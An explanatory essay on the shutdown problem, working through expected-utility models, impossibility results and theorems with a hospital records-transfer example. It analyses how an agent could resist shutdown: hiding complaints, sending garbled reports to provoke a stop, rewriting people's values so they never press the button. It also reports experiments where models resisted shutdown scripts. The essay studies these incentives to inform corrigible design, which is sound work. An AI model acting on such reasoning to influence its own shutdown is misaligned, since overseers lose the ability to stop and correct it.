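# Planning for possible shutdown without gaining a reason to influence it

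## The shutdown button and the two ways to plan around it

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that pursues a goal competently, stops when people tell it to, and does not try to influence whether they do. "The button" stands for any signal people use to tell the agent to stop, and a "press" is the act of giving that signal, whether by flipping a switch or typing a message.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to move its patient records from an old computer system to a new one. The job takes several days, and the managers may call it off at any point, perhaps because nurses complain of missing entries. The fastest plan is to lock the old system and move one kind of data at a time, starting with all the names, then all the prescriptions, then all the allergies. This plan is best if nobody interrupts it. But if the managers stop it on the second day, the new system has no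 allergies in it and the wards cannot open the old one. A slower plan moves one ward at a time and keeps the old system readable until the last ward is done. Wherever the managers stop that plan, every patient still has a complete record in at least one of the systems.

Gaps of this kind harm patients. In November 2025 HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, reviewed 63 of its own and its predecessor's reports that touched on electronic records. In the cases of harm, staff repeatedly needed information about a patient that they could not find in the system. Even a completed transfer can leave records that don't match. In *Impact of an Electronic Health Record Transition on Penicillin Allergy Documentation*, Brinkman, Hughes and colleagues (2026) checked 197 patients with penicillin allergies a year after a children's research hospital had changed systems, and found mismatched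 allergy entries for 72 of them. Errors in the old system probably explain some of the mismatches, since 17 of the 18 patients who answered a request to check their entry said it was correct. But three patients had wrongly lost their penicillin warning. If a transfer stops halfway, the checks that would catch such errors never take place.

An agent that ignores the possible button press when it plans will choose the fast plan, however likely shutdown is. The natural fix for this first problem is to have the agent take the chance of shutdown into account. It then prepares by choosing a plan that leaves a better state behind if it is shut down but does somewhat worse if it is not.

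The repair introduces the second fault, because an agent that weighs the chance of a stop can also work out what that chance depends on, here the nurses' complaints and the managers' reading of the progress reports. If the agent rates a stop as worse than continuing, it has a reason to send the report late or file the complaints where nobody looks. If it rates a stop as better than continuing a transfer that is going badly, it has a reason to provoke one. Either kind of reason is a *stake in the press*, and acting in order to raise or lower the probability of a press is *influencing* it.

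### Expected utility and the three-step model

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, can describe both faults. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and an agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest average. The first fault is a mistake about probability, because the agent plans as if the button had no chance of being pressed. The second can arise even when the agent's probabilities are all correct. If its actions affect the chance of a press, and the pressed and unpressed cases differ in value, the agent can raise its expected utility by shifting that chance.

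Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the situation to three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a1, from a finite set.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, that shows which they did.
3. The agent takes a second action, a2.

The agent has a utility function U(a1, o, a2) and reasons backwards. For every first action and observation it works out the second action that would then be best, A2(a1, o). It then picks the first action that maximises

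Σ p(o; a1) · U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations and p(o; a1) is the probability of observing o after doing a1. In the hospital, a1 is the choice of plan and the first days' work, o is the managers' message or its absence, and a2 is finishing the job or winding it down. The second fault enters through p(o; a1), because the first action can change the chance of a press as well as what follows from one.

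The model uses two utility functions. The agent is to pursue normal utility, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and shutdown utility, U_S, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. U_N is the programmers' first attempt at writing down their own goals, and Soares and colleagues treat it as possibly wrong, which is why there is a button. The obvious way to combine the two functions is to let the agent's utility, U, equal U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is.

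This fails because of scale. Adding a constant to U_S makes no difference to what the agent does once the button is down, but it changes how a press compares with no press. Let v be the value of the agent's default action if nobody presses, and c the value of shutting down after a press. Suppose another action costs χ in normal work and raises the chance of *no* press by δ. If q is the chance of no press under the default action, the agent does better by interfering whenever

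δ · (v − χ − c) > q · χ.

The left side is what the agent gains by making the better case more likely, and the right side is what it loses by interfering. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press if c is low enough, and to cause one if c is high enough. The less the agent loses by interfering, the smaller the gap between v and c that makes interference worthwhile. They regard the second result as potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it. Arbital's online reference entry *Utility indifference* points out that the programmers cannot simply pick a c that matches v, because they cannot foresee the best policies the agent will find, so the agent is likely to expect more from one case than the other.

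An action can satisfy the inequality without being manipulative. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra care to make new software obey shutdown commands, which reassures the people watching. Similarly, the slow plan in the hospital leads to fewer complaints and so fewer button presses. It counts as influencing only if the agent chose it for that effect, and an observer may find it hard to tell whether it did.

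### The five requirements

Soares and colleagues then list what a combined utility function would have to do, at the least:

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down if the button is pressed.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
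5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The second and third requirements together rule out giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent a button press. Only the fourth covers preparing for shutdown, and only as a rule about other agents. No requirement directly covers keeping the old records readable in case the managers call a halt on Tuesday. A designer could make U_S penalize half-moved records, but on a strict reading of the fifth requirement, the agent pursues U_N alone until the button is pressed, and by then the records are already half moved.

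*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a forerunner of the list, describes someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. Armstrong thought this would hardly slow down a very capable AI, which would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An AI that did not care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to interfere with them. Arbital calls Armstrong's report the first proposal for solving any part of the problem technically. Armstrong did not discuss preparing for shutdown, since he wanted the AI destroyed and did not ask what state its work would be in.

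Four years later Armstrong joined Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in replacing the detonator with a button. MIRI announced their report that October (*New paper*, 2014), and they presented it at a workshop in Austin, Texas, the following January. The four called an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, and chose shutdown as the simplest case to study. They did not expect to fit buttons to real agents, and they knew of no proposal that met all five requirements. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong found the same conflict in agents that learn their values from people, because such an agent's existing values give it a motive to steer what it learns next.

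Later authors have restated the problem. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) separates the task of writing a U_S that really means "suspend safely" from the task of building an agent that switches to U_S but has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the list to three demands: the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the button with shutdown requests and drops the ban on causing them, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. In the milder hospital case, an agent that reports its own copying errors makes a press more likely, and the managers would certainly want the report.

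Thorstad also doubts that the existing arguments show much about catastrophic risk. Staying in operation helps with many goals, but an agent may have several goals at once, and respect for what people want could outweigh the rest. The experiments are limited too. In the one Thorstad examines most closely, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A plain instruction to allow the shutdown reduced that to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was wanted. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, draws attention to a less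 reassuring result from Schlatter's experiment, that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. None of this affects the inequality above, which applies to a trained system only so far as that system behaves like a maximiser of expected utility.

### Learning of a press and supposing one

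An agent can consider what happens if the button is pressed in two ways, and the proposed designs differ over which it should use. A fire alarm shows the difference. Suppose a building has a fire on one day in 1,000, and its alarm rings whenever there is a fire and on one in 100 of the other days. Someone who hears the alarm should put the chance of a fire at 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999), or about 9 per cent. If the caretaker sets off the alarm with a test key instead, the chance of a fire stays at 0.1 per cent.

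*Conditioning*, written P(fire | alarm), means updating on the news that the alarm is ringing. *Intervening*, written P(fire | do(alarm)) in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, means supposing that someone has set the alarm ringing from outside. Intervening cuts the alarm off from its usual causes but leaves its effects in place, so people still walk out to the car park.

People also press stop buttons for reasons. If the hospital agent conditions on a press, it should expect that something has probably gone wrong with the transfer, and it could sensibly prepare by keeping an untouched copy of the old data. If it considers do(press), it supposes a stop unrelated to how the transfer is going, and works out what a transfer in its ordinary condition would leave behind. The two suppositions can lead to different precautions.

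Conditioning uses more information, but it lets an agent improve a plan's score without improving the outcome. Arbital illustrates this with an asteroid that is 99 per cent likely to hit the Earth. Suppose an agent judges its plans partly by how things go *given that nobody presses* its shutdown button, and gives that part a fixed weight. It can then arrange for the button to be pressed if, and only if, the asteroid hits. "No press" now implies "no impact", so the unpressed case scores well, although the asteroid is just as likely to hit. Under do(no press) the arrangement gains the agent nothing, because a button set from outside gives no evidence about the asteroid. For the same reason, an agent that reasons only with do() ignores whatever it could have learned from a real press.

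### What a stop leaves running

Cutting power to the server will stop the hospital's agent, but it will not recall what the agent has already sent out. Perez observes that a halted AI agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. In the hospital, a job set for midnight might still delete old entries that the agent had marked as copied, and the pharmacy might keep sending prescriptions to a system that is only partly filled. Yudkowsky gives a more exotic example in *Abortable plans*, in which an AI told to paint a car pink builds self-copying nanomachines for the job, and the shutdown button has no effect on the machines already made.

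Perez usefully separates the model from the program that carries out its output. The program holds the passwords and accounts, so people can block further action by revoking them, whatever the model produces. But revoking a password does not restore a deleted table. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not bring the plants back up, and their capacity takes days to return.

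Engineers met this difficulty long before AI. A chemical plant controls heat and pressure while it runs, and an abrupt halt can release both, so trained operators shut it down in a fixed order. The European Union's AI Act similarly calls for a stop that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state", in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 14*. The Act does not define a safe state, Perez notes, and it is seldom obvious what one would be. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if someone presses the button when it has half finished a building. Stopping the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the structure down would keep part of the agent running for hours or days. Their model assumes that somebody has already written a suitable U_S, which they call unrealistic.

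Even a perfect U_S would guide only the second action, which has to start from whatever the first one left. If the agent has locked the old system and deleted half its tables by noon on Tuesday, and someone presses the button at one o'clock, nothing the agent does then will let the nurses see patients' allergies again in time for the evening medicines. The agent therefore has to prepare for shutdown in its first action, when it can still affect whether anyone presses the button.

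## Working out when preparing for a stop pays

Preparing for a stop has drawbacks, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the stop is and how much damage it would do. Suppose the hospital's agent can choose from three plans. *Quick* is the fast plan described earlier, which leaves the wards without allergy records if somebody stops it halfway. *Staged* is the ward-by-ward plan, which keeps the old system readable throughout. *Small batches* moves a few patients' records at a time, and staff check every record before the next batch starts.

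| Plan | Value if finished | Value if stopped | Expected value at a press probability of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 100 | −60 | 68 |
| Staged | 95 | −5 | 75 |
| Small batches | 60 | 10 | 50 |

The values are illustrative, and zero means the hospital is as well off as if the transfer had never begun. If the managers stop Staged, staff have to work with two systems for a while. Stopping Small batches leaves the hospital slightly better off than before, because the staff have already checked everything that moved. The last column averages the other two, weighted by their probabilities, so Staged comes to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × (−5) = 75. For now, the chance of a press is the same whichever plan the agent picks.

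### The switching points

At a press probability of p, the three plans are worth:

- Quick: 100 − 160p
- Staged: 95 − 100p
- Small batches: 60 − 50p

Quick and Staged are equal when 60p = 5, which makes p one in twelve, or about 8 per cent. Staged and Small batches are equal when 50p = 35, at p = 0.7. Quick is therefore best below 1/12, Staged from there to 0.7, and Small batches above that. (Quick and Small batches are equal at about 0.36, but Staged beats both there.)

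More generally, suppose a precaution gives up k if the agent finishes and saves s if somebody stops the agent. It is worth taking when p, the probability of a stop, is greater than k / (k + s). Moving from Quick to Staged gives up 5 to save 55. Moving from Staged to Small batches gives up another 35 to save only another 15, so it is worth doing only if p is greater than 0.7.

An agent that ignores the button picks Quick, which in expectation does 7 worse than Staged at a press probability of 0.2 and 25 worse at 0.5. But too much preparation can be worse than none. At 0.2, Small batches does 25 worse than Staged and 18 worse than Quick. An agent with little idea how likely a press is could reasonably choose Staged, which is never more than 15 below the best plan, while Quick can be 70 below it.

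### Adding a way to block the button

The agent now gets one more option, *Block*, which sends the nurses' complaints to a folder that nobody reads. Block lowers the agent's utility by 3 whether or not a press comes, and cuts the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0.01. The agent can combine it with any of the plans.

| Plan | Without Block | With Block | Gain from Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 68 | 95.4 | 27.4 |
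| Staged | 75 | 91.0 | 16.0 |
| Small batches | 50 | 56.5 | 6.5 |

Quick with Block has an expected value of 0.99 × 97 + 0.01 × (−63) = 95.4, the highest in the table. An ordinary planner, which just maximises expected value, therefore blocks the button and stops preparing. With the chance of a press at 0.01, far below 1/12, keeping the old system readable is no longer worth 5. But if the managers get through to the agent anyway, the wards will be in the state that Staged would have avoided.

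This can happen even when Block substantially reduces the agent's payoff. At a press probability of 0.2, the agent would accept a reduction of up to 23.4 to block the press. If the reduction is 3, it starts blocking once the chance of a press passes about 3 per cent, well before it would have started to prepare, and it doesn't choose Staged at any press probability. Block would have to reduce the payoff by more than about 11.7 before Staged was the best choice at any probability.

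Preparation weakens the motive to interfere, because a well-prepared agent loses less when it is stopped. The last column shows that Block is worth 27.4 to an agent on Quick and 16 to one on Staged, but even an agent on Small batches would gain 6.5 by blocking.

### Substitutes

Economists have studied the same choice for ordinary risks. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of later work, *Prevention and precaution*, gives sprinklers and seat belts as examples of self-insurance, and stronger doors and window bars as examples of self-protection. In the hospital, Staged is self-insurance and Block is self-protection.

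The two are substitutes, so doing more of one makes the other less worthwhile. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, prove this for a person choosing how much to spend on avoiding illness and how much on limiting the harm it does. When avoiding illness becomes easier, the person does more of that and spends less on limiting the harm. This happens because the expected loss is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, so cutting either factor reduces the gain from cutting the other.

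There are exceptions. In *Strategic Risk Reduction*, Chong (2026) studies someone who cannot buy insurance and has to combine the two methods, as a firm does with firewalls and backups. If one upgrade makes both much cheaper, the firm may do more of both, but only if the saving outweighs the effect of multiplying probability by size. Chong also finds that the more attention a planner gives to the worst cases, the stronger the tendency to substitute one method for the other. The hospital has no such saving, since hiding complaints doesn't make it cheaper to keep the old system readable.

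A householder can choose freely between better locks and a smaller loss because nobody is entitled to burgle the house. But the managers are entitled to stop the transfer, so making a stop less likely instead of reducing the loss from it takes that decision away from them.

Making the agent more cautious doesn't reliably help. Courbage and colleagues report a 1985 result by Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt that a more risk-averse person always spends more on self-insurance but may spend more or less on self-protection. In the hospital, suppose the agent gives an outcome worth x a utility of −exp(−x/50), which makes it weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. It then prefers Staged *with* Block, which it values the same as a guaranteed 88.9, compared with 86.4 for Quick with Block and 53.8 for Staged alone. So this agent both prepares for the stop and prevents it. An agent so cautious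 that it considered only the worst outcome would leave the button alone, but it would choose Small batches, losing 25 in expectation.

Some actions make a bad event both less likely and less harmful. Courbage and colleagues give the example of good brakes, which reduce both the chance and the severity of a car accident. Staged may also do both, since nurses who can still open the old records have less to complain about, which could make a press less likely. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.05 under Quick and 0.02 under Staged. Quick is then worth 92 and Staged 93, so the agent chooses Staged. If the chance under Staged were also 0.05, Staged would be worth only 90 and the agent would choose Quick. The lower chance of a press therefore decided the choice, even though the managers see an agent preparing carefully for a stop.

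### Choosing a value for shutdown

The agent gains from Block because it expects a much lower payoff if somebody stops it than if nobody does. A designer might therefore try to remove the motive by raising the value of being stopped. In Theorems 1 and 2, Soares and colleagues show what happens when that value is wrong. They use the three-step model and assume for simplicity that the agent gets the same payoff, c, for shutting down after a press, whatever it did before.

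As before, v is the value of the default action if nobody presses, q is the chance that nobody does, and blocking costs χ and raises that chance by δ. The two actions are worth:

- default: q · v + (1 − q) · c
- blocking: (q + δ) · (v − χ) + (1 − q − δ) · c

Comparing the two gives the earlier inequality for when interfering pays, which holds whenever c is below

ζ = v − χ − q · χ / δ.

That is Theorem 1, and Theorem 2 has the same proof with the sign of δ reversed. If an action lowers v by χ and makes a press more likely by δ, the agent prefers it whenever c is above v − χ + q · χ / δ.

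In the hospital, interfering lowers the agent's payoff by χ whether or not there is a press, which simplifies the two limits to v − χ / δ and v + χ / δ. If every stop has the same payoff, the agent defaults to Quick, so v is 100. Block lowers the chance of a press by 0.19, and the agent uses it if c is below 100 − 3 / 0.19, or about 84. Suppose the agent can also send a garbled progress report, which lowers its payoff by 3 and raises the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0.99. It sends the report if c is above 100 + 3 / 0.79, or about 104. If c is between 84 and 104, it does neither.

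Soares and colleagues point out that setting c to the most the agent could get if nobody pressed, here 100, removes both motives. But if Block and the garbled report lower the agent's payoff by 0.1 instead of 3, the safe range for c narrows to 99.5 to 100.1.

But a flat payoff of 100 has a serious drawback. Quick is now worth 100 whether or not anyone stops it, while Staged is worth 95 if finished and 100 if stopped. The agent has no reason to choose Staged at any press probability below 1, and the patients bear the damage that the agent no longer counts. Ehrlich and Becker found a similar effect with bought insurance, which tends to replace people's own efforts to limit a loss.

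The designer could instead keep the differences between the plans and add the same amount, K, to every value in the "stopped" column. This preserves the reason to prepare, but the plans need different amounts. It takes 160 to make a stop as good as finishing for Quick, 100 for Staged and 50 for Small batches. At a default press probability of 0.2, the agent's best options are:

| What the agent does about the button | Best plan | Expected value |
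|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | Staged | 75 + 0.2K |
| Blocks it | Quick | 95.4 + 0.01K |
| Provokes a press | Small batches | 7.5 + 0.99K |

Leaving the button alone is better than blocking it only if K is above about 107, and better than provoking a stop only if K is below about 85, so no value of K makes leaving it alone the best choice. The agent blocks the button if K is below about 90, and above that it moves the records in small batches and tries to get itself stopped.

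### Why a constant does not stay right

Even if a single payoff for shutdown works at first, it can stop working when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It now expects more from continuing than from shutting down, so it has a reason to prevent a button press. An agent whose prospects get worse has a reason to cause one, because the payoff for shutdown hasn't changed.

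With the flat payoff, the agent gets 100 if it is stopped. If the hospital adds a second site to the job on Wednesday, finishing becomes worth 130. Leaving the button alone then gives the agent 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 100 = 124, while blocking it gives about 126.7. If the new system turns out to be slow instead, and finishing is worth only 80, leaving the button alone gives 84 and provoking a press gives about 96.8. With these deductions for interfering, the payoff of 100 gives the agent no reason to interfere only while finishing is worth between about 96 and 116.

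The obvious remedy is to recalculate the payoff as the agent's expectations change, but the timing matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version in which the payoff for shutting down equals whatever the agent expects on reaching the state where people can press the button. The agent is then indifferent in that state, but it may still prefer a route that avoids the state if that route offers even a small advantage, such as being able to use the button's hardware for something else. The hospital's agent, for example, might take over the managers' message channel to copy records slightly faster. Setting the payoff to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown removes that advantage, but an agent kept exactly indifferent often has no defined preference between keeping the button and bypassing it.

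### When a press is evidence

Thornley has proved a more general result, which does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility. In Thorstad's account of it, the agent can prevent a press, leave the button alone, or press it. The result applies if the agent's preferences meet several conditions, including transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and if it does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will press the button if it has the opposite preference.

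Thorstad objects that a shutdown request is also evidence that continuing could go badly, so an agent that receives one may prefer to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind tampering with the button after such a request, which breaks one of Thornley's conditions.

The hospital table leaves this out, because it gives Quick the same finished value whether or not the managers wanted to stop it. Block changes the result only in the 19 per cent of cases where it prevents a press. If finishing in those cases is worth x instead of 100, Quick with Block is worth 76.4 + 0.19x, which is less than the 75 for Staged without Block only when x is below about −7. So the agent would prefer Staged without Block only if it believed that overriding the managers would, on average, leave the hospital worse off than if the transfer had never begun. That might be true if the managers had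 noticed that allergy records were being permanently lost, but probably not if they were worried about the budget.

The objection also requires the agent to revise its view of what is valuable when people object. In the model of Soares and colleagues, U_N is fixed. If U_N counts the records moved and ignores whether they are correct, the agent can fully understand why the managers want to stop the transfer and still value finishing it at 100.

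## Deciding which requirement to give up

No single bonus for being stopped made the hospital's agent both prepare for a stop and leave the button alone. The problem doesn't depend on the numbers in that example. Audere (2023) showed in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, that no agent can reliably satisfy two modest-sounding conditions unless its preferences are circular. A designer who wants an agent with consistent preferences has to weaken one of the conditions.

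### Two conditions that conflict

Both conditions involve an event the agent is not supposed to care about, here a button press, and a utility function it is otherwise supposed to pursue.

- *Sane pure bets*: if two options give the same probability of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference*: if one option has a higher expected utility than another given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it, whatever the two options do to the probability of a press.

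An agent that chooses Staged over Quick at a press probability of 0.2 makes a pure bet. Weak indifference applies to Block, which lowers the agent's utility by 3 in both cases. An agent that satisfies weak indifference prefers the same plan without Block, however much Block would reduce the chance of a press.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can bet on either. It should profit from the war without caring who wins. A courier has to carry the bet to one of the countries, and he charges 0.1 if the bet is against the country he visits. He also tends to persuade the local king to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10 per cent chance of winning.

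| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two conditions fix four preferences:

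1. If the courier goes to Northland, the agent prefers to bet on Southland, because 0.8 is more than 0.1 and the odds of the war are the same for both bets (sane pure bets).
2. If the agent bets on Southland, it prefers to send the bet to Southland, which saves the fee whoever wins (weak indifference).
3. If the courier goes to Southland, the agent prefers to bet on Northland (sane pure bets).
4. If the agent bets on Northland, it prefers to send the bet to Northland, which again saves the fee (weak indifference).

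The fourth step leads back to the option the agent rejected in the first. An agent with these preferences has no best option. A trader could keep it cycling through the options indefinitely, charging it a little for each swap. Audere shows how to build a similar case for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

Audere proves that sane pure bets and a more natural demand together imply weak indifference, even though weak indifference may look like more than a designer needs. The more natural demand is that the agent should be indifferent between two options that are equally good given a press and equally good given no press. Suppose option A is better than option B in both cases, and imagine an option C with A's payoffs and B's chance of a press. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers C to B. Since A and C differ only in the chance of a press, the more natural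 demand makes the agent indifferent between them. It therefore prefers A to B, as weak indifference requires.

### The same circle in the hospital

A commenter on Audere's post compared the war to shutdown, with a Northland victory standing for no shutdown and a Southland victory for shutdown. Sending the courier to Northland corresponds to looking dangerous, which makes a shutdown likely, and sending him to Southland corresponds to looking safe. A bet on Northland represents a long, expensive project, such as building factories that somebody would have to wind down carefully after a shutdown. A bet on Southland represents cautious work that people can interrupt without losing much. The courier's fee represents the effort of making harmless work look dangerous or persuading people that a risky project is safe.

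Quick and Staged fit this pattern. Quick alarms the wards, so an agent that wants Quick to look safe has to spend 3 on hiding complaints. Staged alarms nobody, so an agent that wants Staged to look dangerous has to spend 3 on a garbled report. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.9 if the transfer looks dangerous and 0.01 if it looks safe.

| Option | Value if finished | Value if stopped | Chance of a press | Expected value |
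|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, looking dangerous | 100 | −60 | 0.9 | −44 |
| Staged, looking dangerous | 92 | −8 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Staged, looking safe | 95 | −5 | 0.01 | 94 |
| Quick, looking safe | 97 | −63 | 0.01 | 95.4 |

Under sane pure bets, the agent prefers Staged to Quick when both look dangerous, and Quick to Staged when both look safe. Under weak indifference, it prefers each plan without the extra 3, so it prefers Staged looking safe to Staged looking dangerous, and Quick looking dangerous to Quick looking safe. Together these preferences again form a circle.

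An ordinary planner avoids the circular ranking by giving up weak indifference. It ranks the options by the last column and picks "Quick, looking safe", so it accepts a loss to hide the complaints. Because it plans well for the chance of being stopped, it has a reason to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed.

An agent that keeps weak indifference has to turn down at least one of the two good bets. Choosing Quick when the transfer looks dangerous would lose 46 in expectation, while choosing Staged when it looks safe would lose only 1.4. An agent that gave the stopped case a fixed weight of 0.2, whatever its real probability, would make the smaller mistake. It would value the four options, from top to bottom, at 68, 72, 75 and 65, and choose Staged, looking safe. This agent prepares for a stop that is too unlikely to justify it, but gives up nothing to influence the press. Audere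 recommends looking for designs like this, which break a condition in a clear way and limit the loss.

Some designs have no such limit. The 2015 proposal by Soares and colleagues compensates the agent for whatever it loses when someone presses the shutdown button, so the agent neither gains nor loses from a press. Audere imagines offering this agent a bet in a sealed container that nobody opens for almost a year. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody has pressed the button and destroys a million if somebody has. An agent that wants paperclips takes the bet even when a press is nearly certain.

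Another commenter suggested replacing sane pure bets with a condition that counts only the unpressed case. If two options give the same chance of a press, the agent would take the one that does better if nobody presses. This removes the circle, and the commenter did not want an agent with a shutdown button to make contingency plans for itself. Audere replied that such an agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button. In the hospital it would choose Quick however likely a press was, because Quick scores 100 rather than 95 if nobody presses. The change would therefore also remove the agent's reason to protect the patients in case of a press.

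### Three theorems about preference and patience

Thornley reaches a similar conclusion in three theorems. The First Theorem is the result described earlier, that an agent with a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed will act on that preference. The proof assumes Better Chances, Thornley's name for the condition that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y. Thornley considers this close to the least an agent needs to act sensibly under uncertainty.

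The theorem is a problem only if the agent often has a preference between being stopped and continuing. The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent often will, provided its preferences are transitive, complete, and independent of which other options are available. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y, it must prefer any improved version of X to Y.

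Thornley's example is an agent that can run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts in either. For a given running time, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six pairs and has a preference in at least 30. The hospital bonus had the same problem, because an amount that suited one plan was wrong for the other two.

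Preventing or causing a press usually takes time and effort, which might deter an agent. The Third Theorem is about how much an agent will give up to do it anyway. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, and doesn't mind whether a shutdown comes today or tomorrow if it would discover nothing tomorrow anyway. It then prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and being shut down before tomorrow's work. So it would give up today's 50 facts, and all the time and effort it would have put into finding them, to still be running tomorrow.

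The general proof starts from any trade in which the agent accepts less now for more later. If the agent would rather continue than be shut down later, it will also accept less now to avoid the shutdown and collect the later gain. If it prefers the shutdown, it will give up something now to bring the shutdown about and escape a worse continuation. If it is indifferent, both are true. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Patience also makes an agent useful, since one that cared only about its next step could hardly carry out a plan. The theorem is about preferences, so it doesn't establish that the agent will find a way to influence the button press for what it is willing to give up.

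Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a formula for the price in a much simpler model. The agent earns a reward r at every step and faces the same chance p of permanent shutdown at every step. It values each step's reward at γ times the one before, so a γ closer to 1 means more patience. It can also remove the risk for good, at a one-off cost and without earning that step's reward. Removing the risk pays if it costs less than

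γ · r / (1 − γ) − r / (1 − γ · (1 − p)).

The first term is the reward the agent can expect once the risk is gone, and the second is the reward it can expect if it leaves the risk in place. With p at 1 per cent and γ at 0.99, the agent would give up as much as about 49 steps' reward to remove the risk. With γ at 0.9, the result is slightly below zero, so it would give up nothing. But if p rises to 20 per cent, even this less patient agent would give up as much as about 5.4 steps' reward.

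Thornley therefore considers training agents to be impatient. This would work only if influencing whether the shutdown button is pressed always required a greater sacrifice than the agent would make. Less patient agents are also usually less useful.

Thornley also considers training agents to dislike interfering with the button. Trainers could reward an agent for leaving a person's path to the button clear, but the agent might learn only to avoid blocking the path. It could still hide behaviour that people would object to, argue misleadingly against a shutdown, or build a decoy button. The hospital's agent might stop moving complaints to an unread folder and start summarising them blandly. Even a general dislike of interfering might be too weak if the agent later found an opportunity far more valuable than any in training.

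A reader of *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, the version Thornley posted on LessWrong, thought the Third Theorem added little. The reader found it obvious that an agent willing to spend now for later gains would also spend to influence whether it stays on, if it sees a gain or a loss in staying on. Thornley replied that the detail helps in the search for solutions, and that he first thought of giving up completeness while working on the Second and Third Theorems.

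### Whether the conditions are the right ones

The commenter who translated Audere's proof also argued that nobody should want sane pure bets. In the commenter's example, an AI is supposed to raise human intelligence through medicine. It could run careful studies and share the results, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence at once but also rewrites people's values so that they love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of a press is close to zero either way, and the virus brings the benefits sooner, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets would release it.

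The hospital table contains a milder version. Both plans have a 1 per cent chance of a press when they look safe. The chance is low under Staged because the wards have little to complain about, and under Quick because nobody reads the complaints. This difference doesn't count under sane pure bets, so the agent picks Quick. Audere did not present the two conditions as a full account of what a designer should want, and this example is a good reason to treat sane pure bets as a measure of competence only. It fails as a safeguard because the managers can have less control under one plan than the other even when the chance of a press is the same.

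For the same reason, keeping the chance that the shutdown button is pressed constant is not enough. A reader of the *Three Theorems* post pointed out that good work makes people less likely to stop an agent. An agent ordered to keep the chance steady might stir up fears about AI to cancel out that effect, or replace the people at the button with a random number generator. Thornley agreed that a constant chance is the wrong aim. The agent should lack a preference only between options that differ solely in the chance of a press.

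A commenter on *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, another LessWrong post, gave a related reason. An agent could cause button presses that people don't want and prevent an equal number that they do want. The overall chance of a press would stay the same, but people would have lost control of the button.

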